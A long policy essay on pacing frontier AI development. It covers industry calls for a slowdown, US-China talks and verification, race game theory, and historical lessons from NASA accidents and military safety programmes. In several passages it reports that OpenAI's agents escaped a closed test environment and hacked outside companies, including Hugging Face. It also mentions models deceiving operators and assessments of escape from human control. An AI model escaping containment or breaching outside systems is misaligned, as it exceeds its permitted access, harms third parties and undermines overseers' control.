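In 2026 several people building frontier models concluded that accidents had become a greater danger than falling behind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that on 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier laboratory to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face.

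A week later, employees of the leading laboratories published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. The signers included senior executives, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. OpenAI endorsed the statement, saying that "at some point in the future" the world would need to pace AI's advance, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

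Amodei went further on 12 September. He wrote that companies should slow down now, for two reasons. AI was speeding up the development of more AI, and the July break-in showed what a group of misaligned agents would try to do. He acknowledged that the incident was easy to dismiss because "no one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal", but he argued that a more capable swarm with the same faults could have been catastrophic. He proposed three steps:

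1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so they can check its safety practices. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

He hoped to gain an extra year or two for alignment research before models reached critical levels of ability, without asking anyone to stop training them. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how powerful ones might go wrong.

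Garekar reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI backed him, and that Microsoft's Satya Nadella also indicated agreement. One would expect this if they thought they were in the race that Armstrong and his co-authors describe. Each might prefer a slower race but could lose by slowing down alone.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry set its own pace. He points out that Anthropic was already winning the commercial race and preparing to go public. A slowdown that kept every company in its current position would benefit the leader. But Amodei also called on governments to require outside evaluators at other companies, which would give others part of the decision.

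In November, Amodei turned the proposal into an outline for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing in general. Under the speed limit, a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic already runs a 14-day version, according to *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026). Amodei still opposed a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

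The speed limit would reduce the lead far more than a test before release, because it would delay the research itself and make a company wait again for each big improvement. Two waits of 90 days would add up to about six months, and Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven. For this reason, Amodei also wants tight export controls, which he hopes will widen the lead and give American companies time to slow down for safety.

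The plan had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

### The refusals

Trump mainly disagreed about Δq. He told reporters in Ireland that people were "bringing up things that won't happen", according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026), and he later called the warnings "a hoax". He accepted that some guardrails were possible but proposed none, and he said that winning would help deal with the risks. That could be true if the leader used its lead to be careful, as in the version of the model where everyone can see the gap, but not if it kept developing AI at full speed.

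House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted "some guardrails, some safety measures" so that AI "doesn't run away", but he did not want to lose the country's edge over China. He suggested one big meeting of the industry's leaders and said nobody needed to panic. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries wanted action to slow development. Neither gave details, so it is impossible to say what risk either would have accepted.

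David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, wrote that companies could slow down on their own if they thought their unreleased models were frightening, and should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He could argue this without disputing the danger. He added that companies faced huge liability if their products made a damaging cyberattack possible.

The race model shows what is wrong with this advice. Suppose the same two teams have µ = 1 and e = 1, and one decides to be completely safe while the other stays at 0.5.

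| Safety levels | Chance that the first team wins | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Both 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| First team 1, second team 0.5 | 12.5% | 44% |
| Both 1 | 50% | 0% |

If only one team is careful, it gives up most of its chance of winning and hardly reduces the danger, because the careless team usually wins. If both are careful, the danger disappears and neither is worse off. Sacks also suggested that the companies could agree not to build superintelligence, but Amodei notes that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult without government support. Antitrust law, for example, restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce. Sacks's argument about liability is stronger, because liability gives each company a reason to be careful whatever its rivals do. Liability works less well for a disaster so large that the company could not pay for the damage.

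Trump and Sacks also gave conflicting accounts of the companies' motives. Trump said that the regulation they wanted could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Sacks called it regulatory capture, meaning that the leading companies wanted rules to protect them from newer rivals. The same rules can't easily both protect a company and bankrupt it, though they might help some companies and hurt others. Knowing the companies' motives does little to help us judge how likely an accident is.

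The July break-in could not settle the argument. People who fear an accident point to what the agents tried to do, but the agents did little harm, which people who think the danger is exaggerated can cite. The break-in was also one company's failure, which supports Sacks's view that companies should fix their own problems. Amodei replies that milder incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

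### What Trump and Xi agreed

China's leader, Xi Jinping, visited the White House on 24 September, twelve days after Amodei's essay. He called for AI to stay under human control, while Trump resisted limits, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Xi's statement is weak evidence against the claim that China would never hold back, because he gave up nothing by making it and had a good reason to favour limits on an industry in which the United States was ahead.

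The two governments agreed to the more modest steps of setting up a channel for dealing with AI-related incidents, holding talks on AI in November, and signing a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) notes that the meeting left competition over technology unresolved.

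An incident channel does not slow anyone down, but it could stop an accident from becoming a conflict. If American AI agents broke into Chinese computers without their developer's knowledge, as OpenAI's did to Hugging Face, Beijing might take it for an American attack. A quick and credible explanation through the channel could correct that mistake.

Trump rejected global regulation of AI when he met Xi again in Shenzhen in November, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Thorbecke's Bloomberg opinion column *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) calls this "the lowest imaginable bar".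 Trump also mentioned "joint guardrails" but did not say what they were.

Thorbecke is more encouraged by what Chinese companies have done. Tencent's 81-page safety document for its Hy4 model was the first from a major Chinese AI company to include independent evaluations. DeepSeek paid an outside group to assess whether V4 Pro could escape human control, and Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro. But developers published a safety report with only 3.6% of the 857 models in one analysis, which covered 2021 to September 2026. The three companies' steps also concern how they test and release models, and none commits a company to develop AI more slowly.

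### Restraint that depends on the rival

Few prominent people in this debate want the United States to stop while China carries on. The more realistic proposal is for each country to slow down as long as the other does. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee who resigned over AI risk, argued for this kind of "mutual slowing" in September.

Amodei's essay also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the machines that make them. In China's first response, its commerce ministry attacked the essay as a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The race model suggests why it is difficult to combine a slowdown with export controls. The controls may widen the gap, which allows the leader to be safer, but they may also raise enmity, which has the opposite effect. With a gap of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.6.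 If the controls raise the gap to 0.5 but enmity to 1, the safety level falls to 0.5, which makes a disaster more likely.

An agreement would also tempt each side to cheat. In the same model, suppose two evenly matched teams with µ = 1 and e = 1 promise complete safety. If one secretly cut its safety to about 0.82, its chance of winning would rise from 50% to 67%. But it would run an 18% risk of disaster if it won, so its expected payoff would rise only slightly, from 0.50 to 0.54. If the other team caught it and both went back to racing, each could expect 0.25. On these figures, a 15% chance of being caught would make the expected payoff from cheating lower than that from complying. Real governments are less calculating and more suspicious, but the example shows that verification can work without being perfect.

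josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, a LessWrong explainer that draws on academic papers, divides the methods into unilateral and bilateral ones. A country can use the first kind without the other's permission. Data centres big enough to train a frontier model are hard to hide, because satellites can spot the buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. Sales records give a rough count of the chips, and spies or whistleblowers may supply the rest.

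These methods can show how much computing power a country has, but not how that power is used. A data centre that serves customers looks much the same from above as one that trains a forbidden model. To check that, the two governments would need to agree on methods such as placing inspectors inside data centres, or using devices that record how chips are used without revealing the model. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step in making it possible to verify any promise to slow down. But METR staff at Anthropic would reassure Beijing only if it trusted METR, and neither government has offered to let the other's inspectors in.

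The leader can tolerate slower detection of cheating than the follower can. Suppose both countries agree to develop AI at half speed, with China seven months behind, and China secretly returns to full speed. It would gain half a month on the United States every month, so it would need about 14 months to catch up. If American inspectors found the violation within six months, the United States would still be about four months ahead. If the United States cheated instead, China would fall further behind every month and might never recover. China therefore has more reason to demand strict verification than the United States does, although Americans are the ones who usually say that China could not be trusted.

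That margin depends on steady progress. If a secret project used AI to speed up its own research, it could close the gap much faster, and inspectors might have only weeks to find it. Better algorithms could also make the project easier to hide by reducing the number of chips it needs. Both problems grow as AI improves, so a verification system would be easier to build now than after the two governments agree that they need one.

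## Does security framing push safety aside?

Suspicion between the United States and China makes a joint slowdown hard to arrange, and some scholars think that describing AI as a national security race has made the suspicion worse. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) worried that race talk alone would make cooperation harder, and that a real race would make conflict more likely and tempt developers to cut corners on safety.

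Later critics have broadened this into the charge that security framing pushes safety aside. The charge contains six claims about cause and effect, and the evidence for some is much better than for others:

1. Officials redefine safety as defence against adversaries.
2. Secrecy keeps outsiders from checking the work.
3. Deadlines override technical warnings.
4. Supporters of the race treat critics as disloyal.
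5. Companies cite the rival to resist rules.
6. Race talk brings about the race it describes.

### Safety as defence against adversaries

Officials have narrowed the purpose of civilian AI testing. When they renamed the AI Safety Institute, they shifted its focus towards attacks and foreign models. Executive Order 14409 selects models by their hacking ability, so it can miss a model that deceives its operators. The claim that security framing pushes safety aside fits military policy less well, because NSPM-11 requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, which are safety properties.

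Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI lacks a risk threshold, the level of risk above which someone must act. Reactor engineers start with such a threshold and must show that their design stays below it. Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the atomic bomb, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life. He thought experts should measure a risk, but the public and its representatives should decide how much to accept.

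Engineers turn thresholds into requirements for particular devices. On one common scale, a protective system at the highest level can fail no more than once in 10,000 times it is needed, and one at the lowest level no more than once in ten. Nobody has set a comparable figure for a general-purpose AI model used in war. According to Khlaaf and Myers West, AI companies and some AI safety groups have filled the gap with general benchmarks and red-team exercises. But aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design for particular conditions. By the same reasoning, a high score on a general benchmark does not show that a model can tell an ambulance from a missile launcher in heavy rain.

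Khlaaf and Myers West argue that the supposed arms race with China makes fast AI adoption look like a security gain in itself. Vance said in February 2025 that building things such as reliable power plants, not "hand-wringing about safety," would win the AI future. Khlaaf and Myers West reply that safety engineering makes power plants reliable.

Khlaaf and Myers West have stronger evidence that the threshold is missing than they do about why. They trace many of the loose definitions to AI companies' own documents about catastrophic risk. A safety case is usually a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use, but Google DeepMind used the term for something else. A company could make that mistake without thinking about China. Khlaaf and Myers West also dismiss fears about models acting on their own as speculative, which is hard to maintain after OpenAI's agents broke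 into Hugging Face.

Still, when the government drops or shortens a test of an AI model, critics have no threshold like Part 450's casualty limit for judging the result.

### What outsiders can no longer check

The claim about secrecy has the strongest support in recent AI policy. The White House has not published its framework for testing frontier models and has reportedly stopped CAISI from releasing its evaluations. Trump also ended the public list of banned military and intelligence uses of AI, a loss that EPIC criticised. Khlaaf and Myers West point out that two kinds of secrecy now overlap, since companies conceal how they build their models and the armed forces conceal how they use them.

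Rendall and colleagues add that secrecy makes it harder to publicly debate the risks, although they do not yet see anything like the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. The claim also doesn't fit space launch well, because the FAA has published its proposals to loosen safety rules and invited comments.

Secrecy hides much of the evidence about its own effects, so the clearest examples emerge long afterwards. In March 1961 Valentin Bondarenko, a Soviet trainee cosmonaut, died after a fire in a test chamber filled with oxygen-rich air. The Soviet Union concealed his death until 1986. NASA might have learned from it, although American researchers had already had fires in similar chambers.

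### Apollo 1, Challenger and Columbia

NASA has lost three crews in spacecraft accidents, and investigators published detailed findings on each. Those findings are unusually good evidence on whether deadlines override warnings and where the deadlines came from.

Apollo was a race with the Soviet Union from the start, and Kennedy had promised a Moon landing before the end of the 1960s. On 27 January 1967 Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a countdown inside Apollo 1, in a sealed cabin full of pure oxygen, when a fire started. The hatch opened inwards and took at least 90 seconds to open, and all three men died.

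Four months earlier, Hilliard Paige, an executive at the NASA contractor General Electric, had warned Joseph Shea, the manager of the Apollo spacecraft, about fire in pure oxygen and told him not to rely on earlier capsules having used it safely. Shea had told his staff to have flammable material removed from the cabin, but much of it was still there.

National prestige set Apollo's schedule, and money was not the main constraint, since NASA's budget had peaked in 1966. But the board that reviewed the fire during the Apollo 1 launch rehearsal found poor design, workmanship and quality control. Nobody had classified the rehearsal as hazardous, partly because the rocket had no fuel. Managers had mostly failed to recognise the danger, rather than accepting it to save time. Astronauts did not fly again for more than a year and a half, until October 1968, while engineers rebuilt the capsule, but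 NASA still beat the Soviet Union to a Moon landing in July 1969.

The space shuttle program was not in such a race. NASA had promised Congress frequent, cheap flights and planned to increase them from nine in 1985 to 24 a year by 1990. On 27 January 1986, the night before Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F (12°C). They feared that cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings that sealed the boosters' joints. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers. Challenger launched the next morning at about 36°F. A booster joint failed, and all seven people aboard died.

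The Rogers Commission, which President Ronald Reagan appointed to investigate the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, found that the decision to launch was flawed. It said the country's reliance on the shuttle as its main launcher had created "relentless pressure" to fly more often. It found no evidence for a rumour that the White House had wanted Challenger in orbit before Reagan's State of the Union address.

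Security played an indirect part in the Challenger disaster. In 1982 Reagan had made the shuttle the main launcher for military as well as civilian government payloads, which added to the flights NASA had to fit in. But managers had also accepted O-ring damage on earlier flights. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later called this the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to treat a fault as acceptable because it has not yet caused a disaster.

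By the time of the Columbia accident, even the flight rate was modest. Foam from the fuel tank hit the shuttle's left wing during launch on 16 January 2003. Engineers asked three times for images of the wing in orbit, which would have required help from the Department of Defense, but managers did not pursue the requests. The shuttle broke up on its return on 1 February, killing its crew of seven.

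The deadline that contributed to the Columbia accident was 19 February 2004, when NASA was due to launch a section of the International Space Station. NASA's leaders wanted to meet it to convince the White House and Congress that they had the station's costs under control. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also blamed years of tight budgets, during which the shuttle programme lost about 40% of its purchasing power, and the lack of an agreed national vision for human spaceflight.

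Secrecy also contributed. The board concluded that apparently nobody in the mission's chain of command had the security clearance to know what military cameras could show, so managers turned down a check without knowing how useful it would have been.

| Accident | Source of the deadline | Role of prestige or security | Role of budgets and management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo 1 | Race to the Moon | Large | Poor workmanship; an unrecognised hazard |
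| Challenger | Promised flight rate | Indirect, through military payloads | Large |
| Columbia | Space station schedule | Small, apart from classified imaging | Large |

Deadlines can override warnings, as Challenger shows best. But rivalry with another country is only one source of deadlines, and managers under budget pressure have overridden warnings without it. The closest parallel to the White House's target of 1,000 launches and reentries a year is the shuttle's target of 24 flights a year, since both were set well above what the existing equipment and staff could support. The 2028 Moon landing more closely resembles Apollo, but so far NASA has responded by adding a docking test in Earth orbit before the landing.

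The evidence on AI is thinner and points largely to commercial pressure. The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives dismissed safety warnings before the company's models began hacking outside systems, but OpenAI was also competing with other American companies. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials in an AI race might knowingly accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind. That would be worse than Apollo 1, because most of those responsible for Apollo 1 did not see the danger.

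### Critics treated as disloyal

In spring 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders appeared on Capitol Hill with two Chinese scientists and called for more international cooperation on AI rules. Conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials, Transformer reported. Doug Kelly, who runs the Meta-funded advocacy group American Edge Project, said lawmakers like Sanders were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. *The US-China AI war heats up* (2026), an article in the conservative Washington Examiner, suggested that Beijing was working through him.

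Trump has similarly called people who raise the dangers of AI "negative forces", according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026). He has also blamed China for public anger at American data centres, a claim residents dispute, according to a headline linked from The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

The suspicion has some basis. *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate* (Rosen, 2026) describes an OpenAI report that people in China had used its models for influence operations aimed at American debates about AI. OpenAI depends on new data centres, so it has an interest in discrediting their opponents, but it is also well placed to see how people misuse its models. But a foreign campaign against data centres does not show that local opponents got their views from it, or that they are wrong about their electricity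 bills.

The most serious official case is the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, but the two courts that ruled on it disagreed about whether it was retaliation. A clearer case is from 1954, when the Atomic Energy Commission revoked the security clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the wartime work on the atomic bomb. The charges against him included his opposition to a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb, but the commission based its decision mainly on his character and associations. The Energy Department voided the decision in 2022.

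Supporters of the race sometimes treat dissent as disloyalty, but it is much less clear that they have suppressed it. More than a thousand employees of AI companies signed the July statement on pacing AI, and several of those companies' chief executives called for a slowdown in September. The number of people who kept quiet would be better evidence of an effect, but nobody has surveyed officials or engineers to find out how many did.

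### The rival as a lobbying argument

Companies have for years argued against regulation by pointing to China, as Transformer documents in detail. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting facial recognition could make the United States fall behind Chinese competitors. Sam Altman reportedly told intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started a Manhattan Project for artificial general intelligence and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch".

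The same claim entered state politics in 2024 during the debate over SB 1047, a California bill that would have required companies to test powerful models before release. A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". A year later, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on the AI Action Plan. *Against racing to AGI* also notes that OpenAI has used the race to oppose limits on training AI with copyrighted material.

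*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analysed Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024. Industry witnesses often linked American values and leadership to unfettered AI development, and several senators then made the same link. Rijul Gupta, chief executive of DeepMedia AI, warned against copying China's state-driven regulation. China thus served as a reason to avoid rules both because it might overtake the United States and because its own regulation was treated as an example to avoid.

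Gilad Abiri, in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the resulting belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win. Companies can profit from this sacrifice. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* observes that policies to beat China have also encouraged wide government use of AI and cleared the way for new infrastructure, so companies gain customers as well as lighter rules. Rendall and colleagues compare this with earlier cases in which groups with inside knowledge and something to gain exaggerated foreign threats.

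But companies draw different conclusions from the rivalry. In 2025 Amodei called selling advanced chips to China "mortgaging our future", while Lisa Su, head of the chipmaker AMD, wanted to get American technology "out into the world", according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025). Both positions suited the speakers' businesses, though both may have been sincere.

It is harder to tell whether the lobbying works. The investor Marc Andreessen has said that policymakers who favour AI regulation change their tone when he brings up China, according to Responsible Statecraft, but he is describing the success of his own lobbying. Governor Gavin Newsom did veto SB 1047, but in his veto message he mainly objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, regardless of how they were used. Opponents had also made ordinary economic arguments against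 the bill. The next year Newsom signed California's transparency law for frontier models, even though China had not fallen further behind.

### Can talk start a race?

Talk of a race could start a real one if each country's decision to race depends on what it expects the other to do. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that superintelligence creates this kind of situation, which it calls a trust dilemma. Each country would prefer that neither raced, but would rather race than be the only one to hold back.

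| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Country races | 2 | 1 |

Suppose a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability p. Its expected payoff is 3p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, from racing, so holding back is better when p is above 50%. Race talk that lowered p from 60% to 40% could lead two cautious countries to race, even if nothing else changed.

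Talk matters much less in a prisoner's dilemma, where racing alone is more attractive than mutual restraint. If racing alone were worth 4 instead of 2, racing would be worth 1 more than holding back, whatever the country believed about its rival. Someone who expects the winner to dominate the world will probably see the race this way. Katzke and Futerman reply that a technology that powerful would also create risks of war and loss of control, which make racing alone less attractive than it seems.

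Some evidence suggests that talk of an AI race has affected China. Samm Sacks was in Shanghai when the AI Action Plan came out in July 2025. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a meeting there said the plan's opening line about a race for dominance made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a Reuters report that China told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States because of security concerns.

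American proposals that combine safety with restrictions on China may have had a similar effect. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks that linking export controls to safety has made China reluctant to discuss either, according to The News International's *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?* (2026). A review by He and Heeks of writing on an AI "cold war" found critics describing a self-reinforcing militarisation.

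But American officials and companies have talked about an AI race since about 2017, and Rendall and colleagues still do not see China racing openly for superintelligence in October 2026. If nine years of race talk have not made China do so, the effect must be slow or weak, or something else, such as a chip shortage, must be holding China back. Critics who call the race a fiction cannot easily argue that talking about it quickly makes it real. The evidence better supports the milder claim that race talk has made it harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety.

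### Safety regimes that security agencies built

The US armed forces have some of the country's most demanding safety systems. The Columbia board held up the Navy as an example for NASA, admiring the office that runs the Navy's nuclear reactors and the programme that checks submarines for flooding risks. The Navy created the submarine programme after the Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard.

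Admiral Hyman Rickover built the Navy's reactor office during the Cold War, when the Navy badly wanted nuclear submarines. The first went to sea in 1955, and the Navy reports no reactor accident since. The office controls reactor designs and examines reactor crews. Its director serves for eight years, longer than most officers stay in a post, and answers to the Energy Department as well as the Navy. People responsible for a ship's schedule therefore cannot easily overrule those responsible for its reactor.

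Nuclear weapons took longer to make safe. A B-52 bomber broke up over North Carolina in 1961 and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government engineer later concluded that one simple switch had prevented one of them from exploding. In 1968 officials set a one-in-a-million limit on the chance that a weapon would explode with a nuclear yield in an accident. Engineers then spent years persuading the armed forces to replace or modify older weapons.

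In 1962, President Kennedy ordered coded locks, known as permissive action links, for nuclear weapons in Europe, mainly to stop anyone from using a weapon without the president's permission. The locks serve security more than safety, but they show that military leaders will accept a device that could delay them in a war.

Range safety began after a V-2 rocket launched from New Mexico in 1947 went off course and crashed near Ciudad Juárez, Mexico. The armed forces gave safety officers the power to destroy a rocket in flight, and those officers answer to the launch range, not to the rocket's owner. The FAA's rules on flight abort grew out of this practice.

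These cases show that a security mission doesn't always weaken safety, and they suggest when it strengthens it. The agencies themselves stood to suffer much of the harm from an accident, since a reactor fault can sink the Navy's own submarine and a bomb that explodes by accident can kill the country's own people. They also gave someone outside the chain of command the power to refuse. Several of the safety systems followed an accident or a near miss.

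Military AI meets only some of these conditions. Commanders want a model that does not misidentify their own vehicles. But the agencies that must make AI reliable under NSPM-11 also have orders to adopt it without delay. Foreign civilians, moreover, may suffer most from a targeting error. An equivalent of Rickover's office would need the authority to keep a model out of service even when commanders wanted it.

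Security concerns have also led an administration that disliked the word "safety" to support civilian testing. In *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, Cameron (2026) treats the June 2026 testing order as a sharp change of course, and Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026) traces it to security worries about models like Mythos. Some in the industry even wanted to return to regulation like Biden's, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

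This reply has merit, since federal officials now see some models they might otherwise not have seen. But Biden had also relied on a security law, the Defense Production Act, so the two presidents differed in more than whether they appealed to safety or security. The drawback of Trump's approach is that officials test mainly for what worries security agencies and keep the results to themselves.

Supporters of speed also argue that a slower country would lose its say over safety standards. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the "real threat to AI safety" was letting any other nation set the global standard, Transformer reports. Aschenbrenner made a more careful version of the argument, in which the United States builds a lead and then uses part of that lead for safety work. Rendall and colleagues answer that this plan depends on a government that treats safety as an important goal,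 and they doubt that Trump's does.

Leadership probably helps a country spread its standards, because foreign customers often adopt a product and its rules together. But a lead in frontier models is not essential, since the European Union applies its AI Act to any developer that sells there. The United States also has to publish a standard before others can follow it, and keeping the testing framework secret prevents that.

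### Framing or a general dislike of regulation?

Trump might have cut AI and space rules even if China weren't competing in either field. In January 2025 he told agencies to identify ten existing rules to repeal for every new one, whatever the subject. In May 2026 he was at an event about loosening a rule on refrigerants when he told reporters that he had postponed the AI testing order to protect the lead over China, according to Associated Press' *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI* (2026).

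Trump seems to have revoked Biden's AI order more because he disliked it than because of security framing. He promised to repeal it during the 2024 campaign, and Republicans complained in their platform that it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. He revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. David Sacks then said R1 showed that the race was very competitive and that Trump had been right, but Trump had made the decision before R1 came out.

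Some supporters of fast AI development also have reasons that do not involve China. In a 2023 manifesto that Hyams quotes, Andreessen argued that slowing AI would lead to deaths and was a form of murder. Hyams calls the China argument "a self-serving con" and says a government would not sell advanced chips to China if it truly feared the country. That goes too far, since supporters of the sales also defend them on security grounds, but the sales show that fear of China does not by itself determine the administration's policy.

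A dislike of regulation cannot explain why the administration imposed export controls on two Anthropic models in June 2026, or why it set up a testing scheme at all. Security framing probably explains both decisions, which increased government control. They are the best evidence that the framing has an effect of its own, and they count against the claim that it always weakens oversight.

The same testing order is the clearest candidate for security framing weakening safety, because Trump delayed it and then cut the access period from 90 days to 30. Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) reports that several technology executives could not attend the ceremony, which could explain the delay. It would not explain the shorter access period, for which industry lobbying is the likelier alternative explanation.

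Better evidence would compare cases that differ in the framing but little else:

- Researchers could match rules that cost companies similar amounts, some in fields where China competes and some where it does not. If agencies repealed both kinds equally fast, the framing would have added little.
- Drafts and emails could show whether officials raised China before they chose to weaken a rule or only when they had to defend it.
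- Votes and statements could show whether the same legislators became less willing to regulate after a Chinese advance such as R1, compared with legislators who had paid little attention to it.
- An experiment could send congressional staff the same AI bill with a warning about China, a warning about jobs or no warning. If only the China warning lowered support, the framing would have done the work.

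The comparison is simpler for space, where the FAA could rank its proposals by how many more launches each would allow and how much protection each would remove. If national leadership were the real reason for the changes, the FAA would prioritize those that add the most launches. The random reentry option, which would save an applicant less than $6,000, would rank near the bottom, and hiring more reviewers would probably rank near the top.
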